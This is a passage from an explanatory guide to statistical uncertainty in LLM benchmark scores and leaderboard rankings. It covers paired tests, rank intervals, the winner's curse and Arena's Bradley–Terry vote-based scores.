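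Most models fall between these extremes, often closer to the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Runs of the same item form a group, so the design effect applies to them too. The median ρ in this study was 0.74. With that value, A's 500 answers give as much information as about 65 independent items, and the interval is ±8.9 points.

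The general formula separates the two kinds of luck. With N items and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(variance between items + variance between runs ÷ R) / N

Extra runs don't reduce the variance between items, which reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item. For the median model that Zhou and colleagues tested, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%, and for the most variable model by 23%. They estimate that five runs per item are the best use of a budget only when adding an item costs about 70 to 90 times as much as generating another answer. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. If the model's chance of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, as in an example by Miller, repeated runs could narrow the interval by up to 42%.

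Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness. In the same example, at a temperature of 0 the model always gets right the items it usually gets right, and always gets the others wrong. A single run is then no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. For multiple-choice items that need no written reasoning, it is better to score each item by the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which removes all variance between runs.

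### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

An interval of 8.9 points either side is far too wide for a claim about only the 50 items in the example. The items are then fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, which with ρ at 0.74 gives an interval of 1.6 points either side. Treating all 500 answers as independent gives 3.2 points either side, which is too wide for this claim and too narrow for a claim about the wider population of items.

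*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formalizes this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those. The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the intervals differ, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

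Most evaluators want a measure of uncertainty that includes the choice of benchmark items as well as randomness between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that only randomness between runs matters if the goal is to do well on a specific set of questions, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Otherwise, the benchmark is a proxy for an ability, and the uncertainty must also include the choice of items. But the items are rarely a random sample of any population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the newest problems on a website and call the idea of a wider population an idealization.

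Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a small multilingual version of MMLU). They compared averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical model that describes each answer in terms of the language model's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest form it is

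log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the item

where P is the probability of a right answer. If a language model has an 84% chance on an item, its chance on an item one unit harder is 66%. The item difficulties are treated as draws from a bell curve, and averaging P over that curve gives the generalized accuracy.

NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA Diamond. All gave similar accuracies. For benchmark accuracy, intervals based on the ordinary standard error were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, those intervals were valid, but intervals that used several runs per item were narrower, and those from the GLMM were the narrowest.

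The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple form above assumes that the more capable of two models is more likely to answer each item correctly. Ash and Birch, the invented models from the first section, don't fit this assumption, because Ash was better at history and Birch was much better at chemistry. An evaluator can add terms for each subject, but has to notice the problem first. NIST says that GLMMs give accuracies similar to simple averages when well specified, and that they offer some ways to check the assumptions.

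A GLMM can also provide information about the items. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. Such estimates can also help identify faulty questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions for the tables, and more between runs of the same question for the fallacies. New questions would therefore be more useful for improving the precision of the table score, and repeated runs for the fallacy score.

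### Comparing two models on the same items

With separate standard errors for A and B, the obvious way to get the error of the 2-point gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 2.4 points

which gives a 95% interval of −2.7 to +6.7. This is correct if the models answered different items. If they answered the same ones, it wastes information, because both models tend to do well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

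A paired comparison uses the difference on each item. The difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. If a is the share of items that only A gets right and b the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the gap is

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

The table shows two ways in which the same scores could arise.

| | 70 disagreements | 18 disagreements |
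|---|---|---|
| Both right | 380 | 406 |
| Only A right | 40 | 14 |
| Only B right | 30 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 76 |
| Scores of A and B | 84% and 82% | 84% and 82% |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Paired 95% interval for the gap | −1.3 to +5.3 | +0.3 to +3.7 |

With 70 disagreements, the data are compatible with B being slightly better. With 18, the interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. (An evaluator who compares many pairs of models needs a stricter standard, which the next section covers.) Readers can't tell which case applies from the totals alone, since 420 and 410 right answers are possible with anything from 10 to 170 disagreements, and this is a strong reason to publish item-level results.

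For readers who have only the totals, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The rule works well in the first case, where the paired standard error is 1.7 points and the standard error of A's score is 1.6. In the second case, it gives a standard error twice as large as the true one, which can happen when two models are very similar, such as two versions of the same model.

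Wang also found that repeated runs help paired comparisons much more than one might expect from the results of Zhou and colleagues. The 14% and 23% limits apply to a single score, where most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between items. Much of that variance cancels in a paired comparison, so randomness between runs makes up a larger share of the rest, and averaging over runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

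### Overlapping intervals and ties

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied. The separate intervals for A and B depend only on the totals, so they are the same in both columns of the table, and they overlap between 80.8 and 85.4. Yet A is significantly better in the second column.

Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie in an unpaired comparison either. Suppose that A scored 84% on 500 items and a third model scored 79% on 500 different ones. Their 95% intervals, 80.8 to 87.2 and 75.4 to 82.6, overlap, but the interval for the gap is +0.2 to +9.8, which excludes zero. Two intervals of equal width overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors of a single score, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant. If two 95% intervals don't overlap at all, however, the difference is significant.

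An interval for the gap between two models' scores doesn't prove a tie just because it includes zero. *BudgetBench* (2026), a pilot benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gives this warning about its own results. For example, an interval of −1.3 to +5.3 is compatible with no difference, but also with a 5-point lead for model A. To claim that two models are practically equal, an evaluator should decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that gap in either direction.

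Miller comes close to making this mistake in a fictional example. The model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two benchmarks out of three, but only Galleon's lead on the third is significant. Miller writes that a careful analyst would tend to conclude that Galleon is better overall. But the intervals for Dreadnought's two leads run from 1.0 points behind to 7.2 ahead and from 0.7 behind to 6.1 ahead, so the data still favour Dreadnought on those benchmarks.

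### How many items a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size if it exists. A gap is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Solving for the number of items gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where δ is the true gap and v is the variance of the difference on one item. If A and B disagree as often as in the first column of the table, v is 0.14, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,700 items. At the disagreement rate in the second column, about 700 are enough. If the models answer different items, each needs about 5,500.

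With 500 items and the higher rate of disagreement, the test would detect a true 2-point gap only about 22% of the time. When it did find A ahead, the measured gap would be at least 3.3 points, well above the true one.

In a similar case, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many benchmarks have fewer because expert questions are expensive. For a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that running each model ten times per item instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. This assumes that item difficulty is evenly spread and that the two models agree moderately on which items are hard. Even with ten runs, the benchmark is too small to separate models two or three points apart.

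Few neighbouring models on a leaderboard differ by enough to pass such tests. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, paired comparisons that accounted for repeated runs did not establish which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

### Benchmarks with few items

The bell curve is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the number of items falls. If a model gets all 20 items on a test right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as though the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. The bootstrap also did poorly.

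For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with p the observed score and z = 1.96. For 20 right answers out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates on the results, which gives almost the same range here. With larger samples the choice hardly matters. A's Wilson interval is 80.5 to 87.0, against 80.8 to 87.2 from the ordinary formula. The difference is more important for a handful of safety trials, where a model may not fail even once.

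The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. But Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the ordinary ones. They don't give a minimum number of items for using the ordinary formula safely, because it depends on the data.

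Small paired comparisons are harder. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models' results, but Arawjo reports that its accuracy falls beyond about 125 items. For items scored right or wrong, a simple check is the sign test, which ignores the items on which the models agree and treats each disagreement as a coin toss. The check is worthwhile in the second column of the table because the models disagree on only 18 of the benchmark's 500 items, with 14 favoring A and 4 favoring the other model. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, so A's lead is still significant.

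## Turning scores into ranks with a stated uncertainty

Most people who open a leaderboard want to know whether the top model is really the best. A confidence interval on each score doesn't answer that. Model A's interval in the previous section, 80.8 to 87.2, describes only A, but to be the best, A has to beat every other model on the list, and that takes a separate comparison with each one. People also single out the top model only after seeing the results. Some model always finishes first, even when all of them are equally good, and the one that does has probably had some luck.

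A rank interval deals with the many comparisons. It is the range of ranks a model could truly hold, at a stated confidence. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to build one from paired tests on the same items. (They give the best model the highest number. Here rank 1 is the best, so their two bounds swap places.)

### From pairwise tests to a range of ranks

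Suppose three more invented models, C, D and E, take the 500-item benchmark on which A scored 84% and B scored 82%. C scores 81%, D 76% and E 70%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every paired difference has a standard error of 1.7 points.

The evaluator first tests each pair of models in both directions, for example whether A is better than D and whether D is better than A. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. A leads D by 8 points, or 4.7 standard errors, so the p-value for "A is better than D" is about one in a million. Five models make ten pairs, so there are 20 tests.

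The evaluator then corrects for the number of tests. If all five models were equally good and every p-value below 0.05 counted as a finding, nearly half of all such benchmarks would produce at least one false finding. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and accepts only p-values below 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the k-th of K if

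p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05/(K − k + 1)

It stops at the first p-value that fails, and everything from there on counts as unproven.

| Claim | Lead in points | Lead in standard errors | p-value | Holm's limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better than E | 14 | 8.2 | under 0.000001 | 0.0025 | yes |
| B better than E | 12 | 7.1 | under 0.000001 | 0.0026 | yes |
| C better than E | 11 | 6.5 | under 0.000001 | 0.0028 | yes |
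| A better than D | 8 | 4.7 | 0.000001 | 0.0029 | yes |
| B better than D | 6 | 3.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0031 | yes |
| D better than E | 6 | 3.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | yes |
| C better than D | 5 | 2.9 | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | yes |
| A better than C | 3 | 1.8 | 0.039 | 0.0038 | no, stop |

The limit can rise with each accepted claim while the chance of accepting any false claim stays at or below 5%. Suppose 13 of the 20 claims are false. Before its first mistake, the method can have accepted at most the seven true claims, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05/13. The chance that any of the 13 false claims has a p-value below 0.05/13 by luck is at most 13 × 0.05/13, which is 5%. This argument holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters because all the models answered the same items.

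The last step is counting:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse

No model is significantly better than A, and two are significantly worse, so A's rank is between 1 and 3. The same goes for B and C. Three models are significantly better than D and one is significantly worse, so D is fourth, and E is fifth. Without the correction, A's lead over C would have been significant, and A's rank would have been 1–2 and C's 2–3. Bonferroni's limit would have given the same ranks as Holm's, but if C had scored 80.7, its lead over D would have had a p-value of 0.0028, which is significant under Holm's limit but not under Bonferroni's.

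Because the correction covers all 20 tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that all five intervals are right at once. Someone who chose a single model in advance can correct only for the tests that involve it, which usually gives a narrower interval. Neuhof and Benjamini call this marginal coverage. Most leaderboard readers pick a model after seeing the ranking, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage isn't enough in that case.

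A leaderboard may distinguish many of its entries without establishing which is best. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories in several media, compares 32 configurations and applies Holm's correction to all 496 pairs. The gap between the top two was 0.02 points on the benchmark's scale, with an uncorrected 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. But 12 of the configurations relied on three large language models, and all 240 comparisons between these and the other 20 favoured the large models after correction.

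### Checking the ranks before the run is finished

All of this assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance and checks the results once. In practice, people watch the standings and stop when the order seems clear, and each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rank intervals 200 times during each run. At a nominal error rate of 5%, between 30% and 51% of runs contained at least one false statement about rank, depending on the method.

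Their alternative stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. For each pair of models, in each direction, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on the first model outscoring the second on the next item. If the first model is no better, the gambler's money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. An evaluator who sees it reach 20 can therefore stop and call the first model better. Five models give 20 such claims to test, so a simple correction raises the threshold to 400 units. Khosravi and Huo use a more efficient correction that tests whole orderings of the models, and report that a single check planned for the halfway point loses little compared with the best ordinary methods. The items must come in random order, and the list of models must be fixed at the start, which rules out a public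 leaderboard that adds a model every week.

### The unit of analysis

The standard error of a difference depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation, and this choice can determine whether a ranking looks certain. Neuhof and Benjamini show this with MMLU results for 15 models on 57 subjects. They took 100 questions from each subject, with answers to each question under 100 versions of the prompt, so each model has 570,000 graded answers.

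Treating every answer as a separate unit shrank each model's rank interval to a single rank. Averaging the answers within each subject and treating the 57 subjects as units made the intervals overlap, and three different models could have held fourth place. The average gap between any two models is the same in both analyses, but the estimate of its uncertainty differs.

In a hypothetical comparison, one model leads another by an average of 2 points across 57 subjects, and the lead has a standard deviation of 8 points from subject to subject. Using subjects as units gives a standard error of 8/√57, or about 1.1 points, so the lead is less than two standard errors. If the models disagree on 14% of answers, as A and B did, treating 570,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 points, and the same lead is 40 standard errors.

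Counting every answer ignores that 100 of them come from the same question, and Neuhof and Benjamini limit that analysis to the particular test. Counting subjects instead supports a claim about other similar subjects, which is much closer to what people mean when they say one model knows more than another.

The third analysis used the 100 prompts as units, and its ranks were nearly as precise as those from single answers. A random 57 of the prompts gave consistent results, so the precision doesn't come from having more prompts than subjects. It is also compatible with the large prompt effects in Parupudi's fragility grid. Averaging over 100 prompts removes much of the luck of using one, whereas MMLU has only 57 subjects and the models' relative strengths vary a lot from subject to subject.

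Almost all the models were statistically equivalent in virology, but they fell into several groups in clinical knowledge. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

### A model's rank on a new task

Somebody choosing a model may care less about its average rank than about where it would come on a task that nobody has tested. In a second paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini construct a rank prediction interval for this purpose. They compute a model's rank interval on every task, sort the best possible ranks and the worst possible ranks separately, and cut off some of the extremes at each end. With N tasks and an allowed miss rate of α, the position to use, counting in from each end, is

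k = (N + 1) × α/2, rounded down

For MMLU they built the intervals from 47 subjects and kept ten for testing. With α at 0.5, k is 12, so the prediction interval runs from the 12th-best of the 47 best possible ranks to the 12th-worst of the 47 worst possible ranks. If a new subject comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its bounds are equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted lists, so each has at most a 12 in 48 chance of falling outside the prediction interval. Adding these two chances to the 5% error rate of the single-subject intervals gives a total risk of at most 55%.

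The guarantee is therefore only 45%. In the simulations without ties or correlated models, intervals with this setting contained 73% to 99% of the true ranks, more than guaranteed, because the guarantee is based on the worst case at every step. An evaluator can choose a 90% guarantee, but with 47 subjects k is then 1, and the interval runs from the best rank possible on any subject to the worst. More questions per subject would narrow the interval only up to a point, because a model that is strong in law and weak in chemistry has different true ranks in those subjects.

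Two models can also have the same interval for different reasons. On TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, two leading models had identical prediction intervals. One model's ranks fell in a narrow range on datasets where the answer is a number, and the other's did so on datasets where the answer is a category. Anyone who knows which kind of task they face should look at the ranks for that kind.

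All of this assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That may be true of a new exam subject, but it isn't true of summarizing a firm's sales reports when the old tasks are subjects like virology and abstract algebra, and changing α does not correct for the difference.

### Why the bootstrap fails for tied models

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) uses a simpler method to get a range of ranks for its leaderboard. The evaluator bootstraps the items, ranks the models on each resample and reports the range of ranks each model gets. This method fails when models are truly tied.

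Neuhof and Benjamini tested rank intervals in simulations, with nominal coverage rates between 90% and 98%. Bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. With ties, intervals based on Holm's method contained them 98% of the time.

The bootstrap fails because each redraw starts from the observed scores, and so treats a lucky lead as a real one. If ten models are equally good, Neuhof and Benjamini count every rank from 1 to 10 as true for each of them, so each model's interval has to contain all ten ranks. But the model that was luckiest on the original items will almost never come last in a redraw, so its interval stops short of 10. This strict definition causes part of the failure, but the bootstrap also fails under a less strict one. Khosravi and Huo's definition gives all ten models rank 1, and the unluckiest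 model's interval will usually miss that rank.

Near-ties at the top of a leaderboard are more common than exact ties and cause much the same trouble. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by redrawing fewer items than the benchmark has, for example 268 items for a 500-item benchmark. The smaller redraws are noisier, so a small lucky lead matters less in them.

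### The set of models that might be best

A full ranking of five models has to control the chance of error across 20 claims. Identifying only the models that could be the best involves fewer claims, so the answer can be more precise. A method called multiple comparisons with the best compares each model with its strongest rival and drops the model if it is significantly worse. The remaining models form a confidence set for the best, which contains the truly best model at the stated confidence level.

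To set the cut-off for a significant gap, the evaluator needs to know how far a model can trail its luckiest rival by chance. The paired bootstrap estimates this by repeatedly redrawing the items and recording the largest movement of any gap from its observed value. Because it measures these movements and not ranks, it avoids the problem with ties. For five models with equal standard errors, the cut-off for 95% confidence is about 2.2 standard errors, or 3.7 points in the example. A, B and C are within 3.7 points of the top, so they stay in the set. The full ranking required a lead of about 4.5 points at the stage where Holm's method stopped, so a model 4 points behind A would have kept first place as a possible rank there but would have dropped out of this set.

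*The Leaderboard Lottery*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this method to data calibrated to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the prompts were redrawn at random, the reported winner was truly the best model in 0% to 58% of cases. The 95% confidence sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time, but they held between 8 and 35 models. The paper compares the winner's success rate with a nominal 95%, which is a little unfair because a plain list of scores has no stated confidence level. The percentages also depend on how close together the calibration placed the true scores. If dozens of models were nearly equal, the top scorer would seldom be the best, and picking the wrong one would make little difference.

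Confidence sets can be smaller than this. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applies a different correction to votes from Chatbot Arena and gets a set of one model.

### How much the top score overstates

Even if the winner is as good as its rivals, its score is probably too high. This is called the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

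Suppose that ten models all have a true score of 84%, and that each observed score has an independent error with a standard error of 1.6 points, as A's did. The top score stays within x standard errors of the truth only if all ten errors do. The probability of that is

P(highest error ≤ x) = Φ(x)¹⁰

where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw from a standard bell curve is below x. This reaches one half at x = 1.5, so half the time the top score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 1.54 standard errors, and 1.54 × 1.6 is about 2.5 points. The leaderboard would typically show a winner with 86.5%, although no model on it is better than 84%. With two models the overstatement would be 0.9 points, and with a hundred it would be 4.0.

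The winner's confidence interval also contains the true score less often than it should. An ordinary 95% interval for any one of the ten models falls entirely below the true score 2.5% of the time and entirely above it another 2.5%. The winner's interval is entirely above the true score whenever at least one of the ten errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it contains the true score only about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%, of the time.

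When models answer the same items, their scores share some random error, which doesn't affect which model ranks first. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A paired standard error of 1.7 points implies a correlation of 0.44, which reduces the overstatement from 2.5 points to about 1.85.

Getting this correlation right takes some care. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five versions of one small Qwen model on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all the items together it was 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, the kind of number a leaderboard would rank by, it was 0.46. GSM8K has about a tenth as many items as MMLU, so its score is noisier and accounts for 91% of the variance of the average, and the versions agreed less on it. For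 ten equal models, the first figure would imply an overstatement of 0.8 points and the second 1.8. (When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single items, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92, so the unit of analysis matters here too.)

Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement on 14 real benchmarks. For each redraw, they took the model that came first and measured how far its score in the redraw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average excess, scaled down because the redraws are smaller. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. It was largest for a set of instruction-following tasks with only 50 items.

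To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. These errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark because scores from half as many items are noisier. The correction removes most of the bias, but they acknowledge that it can overcorrect when the true gaps are about as large as the noise.

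The same redraws show no clear winner on SWE-bench Verified. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier, using rank intervals that cover 80% of the redraws. With the more usual 95% intervals, the top tier grows to 24 systems.

If new items are available, a much simpler remedy is to run the winner on them and report that score. If not, the evaluator can use one of two kinds of corrected interval, which Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*. The first contains the winner's true score 95% of the time on average over whichever models might have won, while the second does so 95% of the time for this particular model, given that it won. A buyer about to sign a contract for the winner needs the second kind.

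The winner's curse also applies to choices that never appear on a leaderboard. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the best score from a round of tuning on MMLU-Pro can be too optimistic and can change which system an evaluator would deploy. A company that tests many private versions of a model and publishes only the best score inflates its result in the same way, and outsiders can't see how many other versions it tested.

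### Differences too small to matter

With enough items, a gap of a tenth of a point between two models' scores can be statistically significant. An indifference margin prevents such a small gap from affecting the ranks. The evaluator chooses the smallest gap that would matter in practice and tests whether one model leads another by more than that.

With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator subtracts 2 from every lead in the example before dividing by the standard error. Under Holm's method, only four leads are now significantly larger than 2 points: those of A, B and C over E, and that of A over D.

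| Invented model | Score | Ranks, no margin | Ranks, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| B | 82 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| C | 81 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| D | 76 | 4 | 2–5 |
| E | 70 | 5 | 4–5 |

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the same margin to MMLU. The models had previously separated into single ranks when every answer was treated as a unit, but with the margin their intervals overlapped.

B's observed score is still 6 points higher than D's, so the overlap in their ranks doesn't prove a tie. An evaluator also can't form groups of equal models by linking neighbours, because B is within 2 points of A and C is within 2 points of B, but C is 3 points behind A. *What Comes Next?* does not turn such chains into tied tiers for the same reason. The evaluator should choose the margin based on the intended use, for example the consequences of a wrong answer. Anyone who sets it from the data instead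 should use some of the items to set the margin and different items for the tests.

### Do cautious ranks hide progress?

On SWE-bench Verified, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' scores are inflated by 0.9 points, and note that seven of these rises were smaller than that. They advise developers to claim a record only if their model leads by more than the estimated inflation.

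That comparison is too strict a test of the individual rises. Luck had also inflated the old record, because it was a winning score, so the difference between the two scores is less inflated than either one. A rise of 0.8 points may well be real, but it is too small to prove on 500 items. A paired test between the old and new leaders would be a better check than comparing the rise with the size of the correction.

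If the median of 13 rises in the record is 0.8 points, at least seven of them were 0.8 points or more, so the record rose by at least 5.6 points over the year. That is more than three times the paired standard error of 1.7 points. A reader can be confident that systems improved during 2025, but can't tell which of the 13 releases were real improvements.

A difference of one rank is poor evidence of progress. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that only three had a statistically significant gap. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. With 395 models on one scale, most neighbours will have close scores, so we can infer very little from these gaps about the difference between the 1st model and the 100th.

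The objection is right that rank intervals published on their own hide the size of the gaps, as single ranks do, so the scores and the intervals for the gaps should appear next to them. If A, B and C cost the same and suit the task equally well, A is still the best guess, even though its rank is uncertain. Developers who want credit for one-point gains need larger benchmarks, which quickly become expensive. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation of the top score takes about four times as many items.

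## Checking a ranking built from users' votes

The paired tests in the last two sections need models that answered the same items. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), users normally vote between only two models' answers to each prompt, and models ranked next to each other may rarely have been compared directly. One public dataset of early Arena votes has 57,477 votes on 64 models, an average of about 28 for each possible pair. The operator therefore has to infer most comparisons from how the two models did against others.

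### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each competitor a strength θ and derives win probabilities from differences in strength:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A wins 60% of its votes against B (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B wins 75% against C (3 to 1), A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if users have never compared A and C directly. Because the formula gives each model a single strength, it can't represent A doing worse against C in particular.

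To estimate the strengths, the operator looks for the values that make the observed votes most probable. This means maximizing the sum, over all votes, of

y log P(i beats j) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(i beats j))

where y is 1 if i won and 0 if j won. Adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, so the operator fixes one of them. At the maximum, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model, given the opponents it met, equals the number it actually got.

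The formula does not account for ties. Arena therefore counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Discarding ties instead can change the win rate. If a model wins 400 votes against a rival, loses 200 and ties 400, Arena's method gives it a win rate of 60%, while discarding the ties gives 67%.

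Arena then rescales the strengths into the four-digit scores on the leaderboard. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, the open model Mixtral-8x7b always has a score of 1,114. On the usual base-10 scale, a lead of D points means

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 70-point lead of a model that wins 60% of its votes is therefore large. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. By the power formula for comparing two models, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of telling 51.4% from a coin toss needs about 9,500 direct votes between them. (Ties add less noise than wins and losses, so the number is lower if they are common, and votes against other models also help.)

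### From scores to ranks

Arena formerly took its ranks from the confidence intervals. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now sorts the models by score, gives each a unique rank and prints a "rank spread" beside it. If a model's interval runs from L to U, the rule is

best possible rank = 1 + number of models whose L is above this model's U

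worst possible rank = 1 + number of other models whose U is above this model's L

(Arena's own wording of the second line leaves out "other". Read literally, it would also count the model itself, and the last of four models could come fifth.)

| Invented model | Score | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Fir | 1,497 | 1,491–1,503 | 2 | 1–3 |
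| Hazel | 1,492 | 1,488–1,496 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Larch | 1,480 | 1,475–1,485 | 4 | 4 |

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A single test of Elm against Hazel would find the 8-point lead significant if the errors in their scores are independent. Arena's rule is stricter than such a test, but unlike Holm's method, it doesn't adjust for the number of models. On a list of a hundred models, about five of the 95% intervals should miss the model's true score.

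According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 the site stopped using the bootstrap to calculate the intervals and switched to a formula that gave nearly the same results with much less computation. It also began giving less weight to the most common kinds of battle, so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. This change in weighting widened the intervals and produced more ties. In the same month, the site strengthened two filters. One limits the votes on very common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which make up less than 4% of the total.

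Outsiders can repeat the calculation with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* code, which includes an example that fits scores and intervals to a public set of votes. Because LMArena releases only a fraction of its votes, they can check the method but not the exact ranks on the current leaderboard.

### Removing the votes that matter most

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top model. Trying every possibility is impractical, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes from 57,477, and each would require fitting the model again. They estimate the effect of each vote instead. Removing one vote changes the strengths by approximately

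−H⁻¹x(y − p)

where x marks the two models in the vote, y is the result, p is the probability that the fitted model gave to a win, and H measures how much information all the votes contain about the strengths. The term y − p is large when the result was a surprise, so upsets have the most influence.

The method starts with the closest pair of models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place. It ranks all the votes by how much removing each one would narrow the gap, removes the most influential, and refits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It reports a change only if the order changes in the refit. The search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order, because it adds up the effects of single votes and some votes matter only in combination. Each count below is therefore an upper limit on the number of votes needed. Checking a dataset of about 50,000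 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes | Removals that changed first place | Removals that changed the top group, by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
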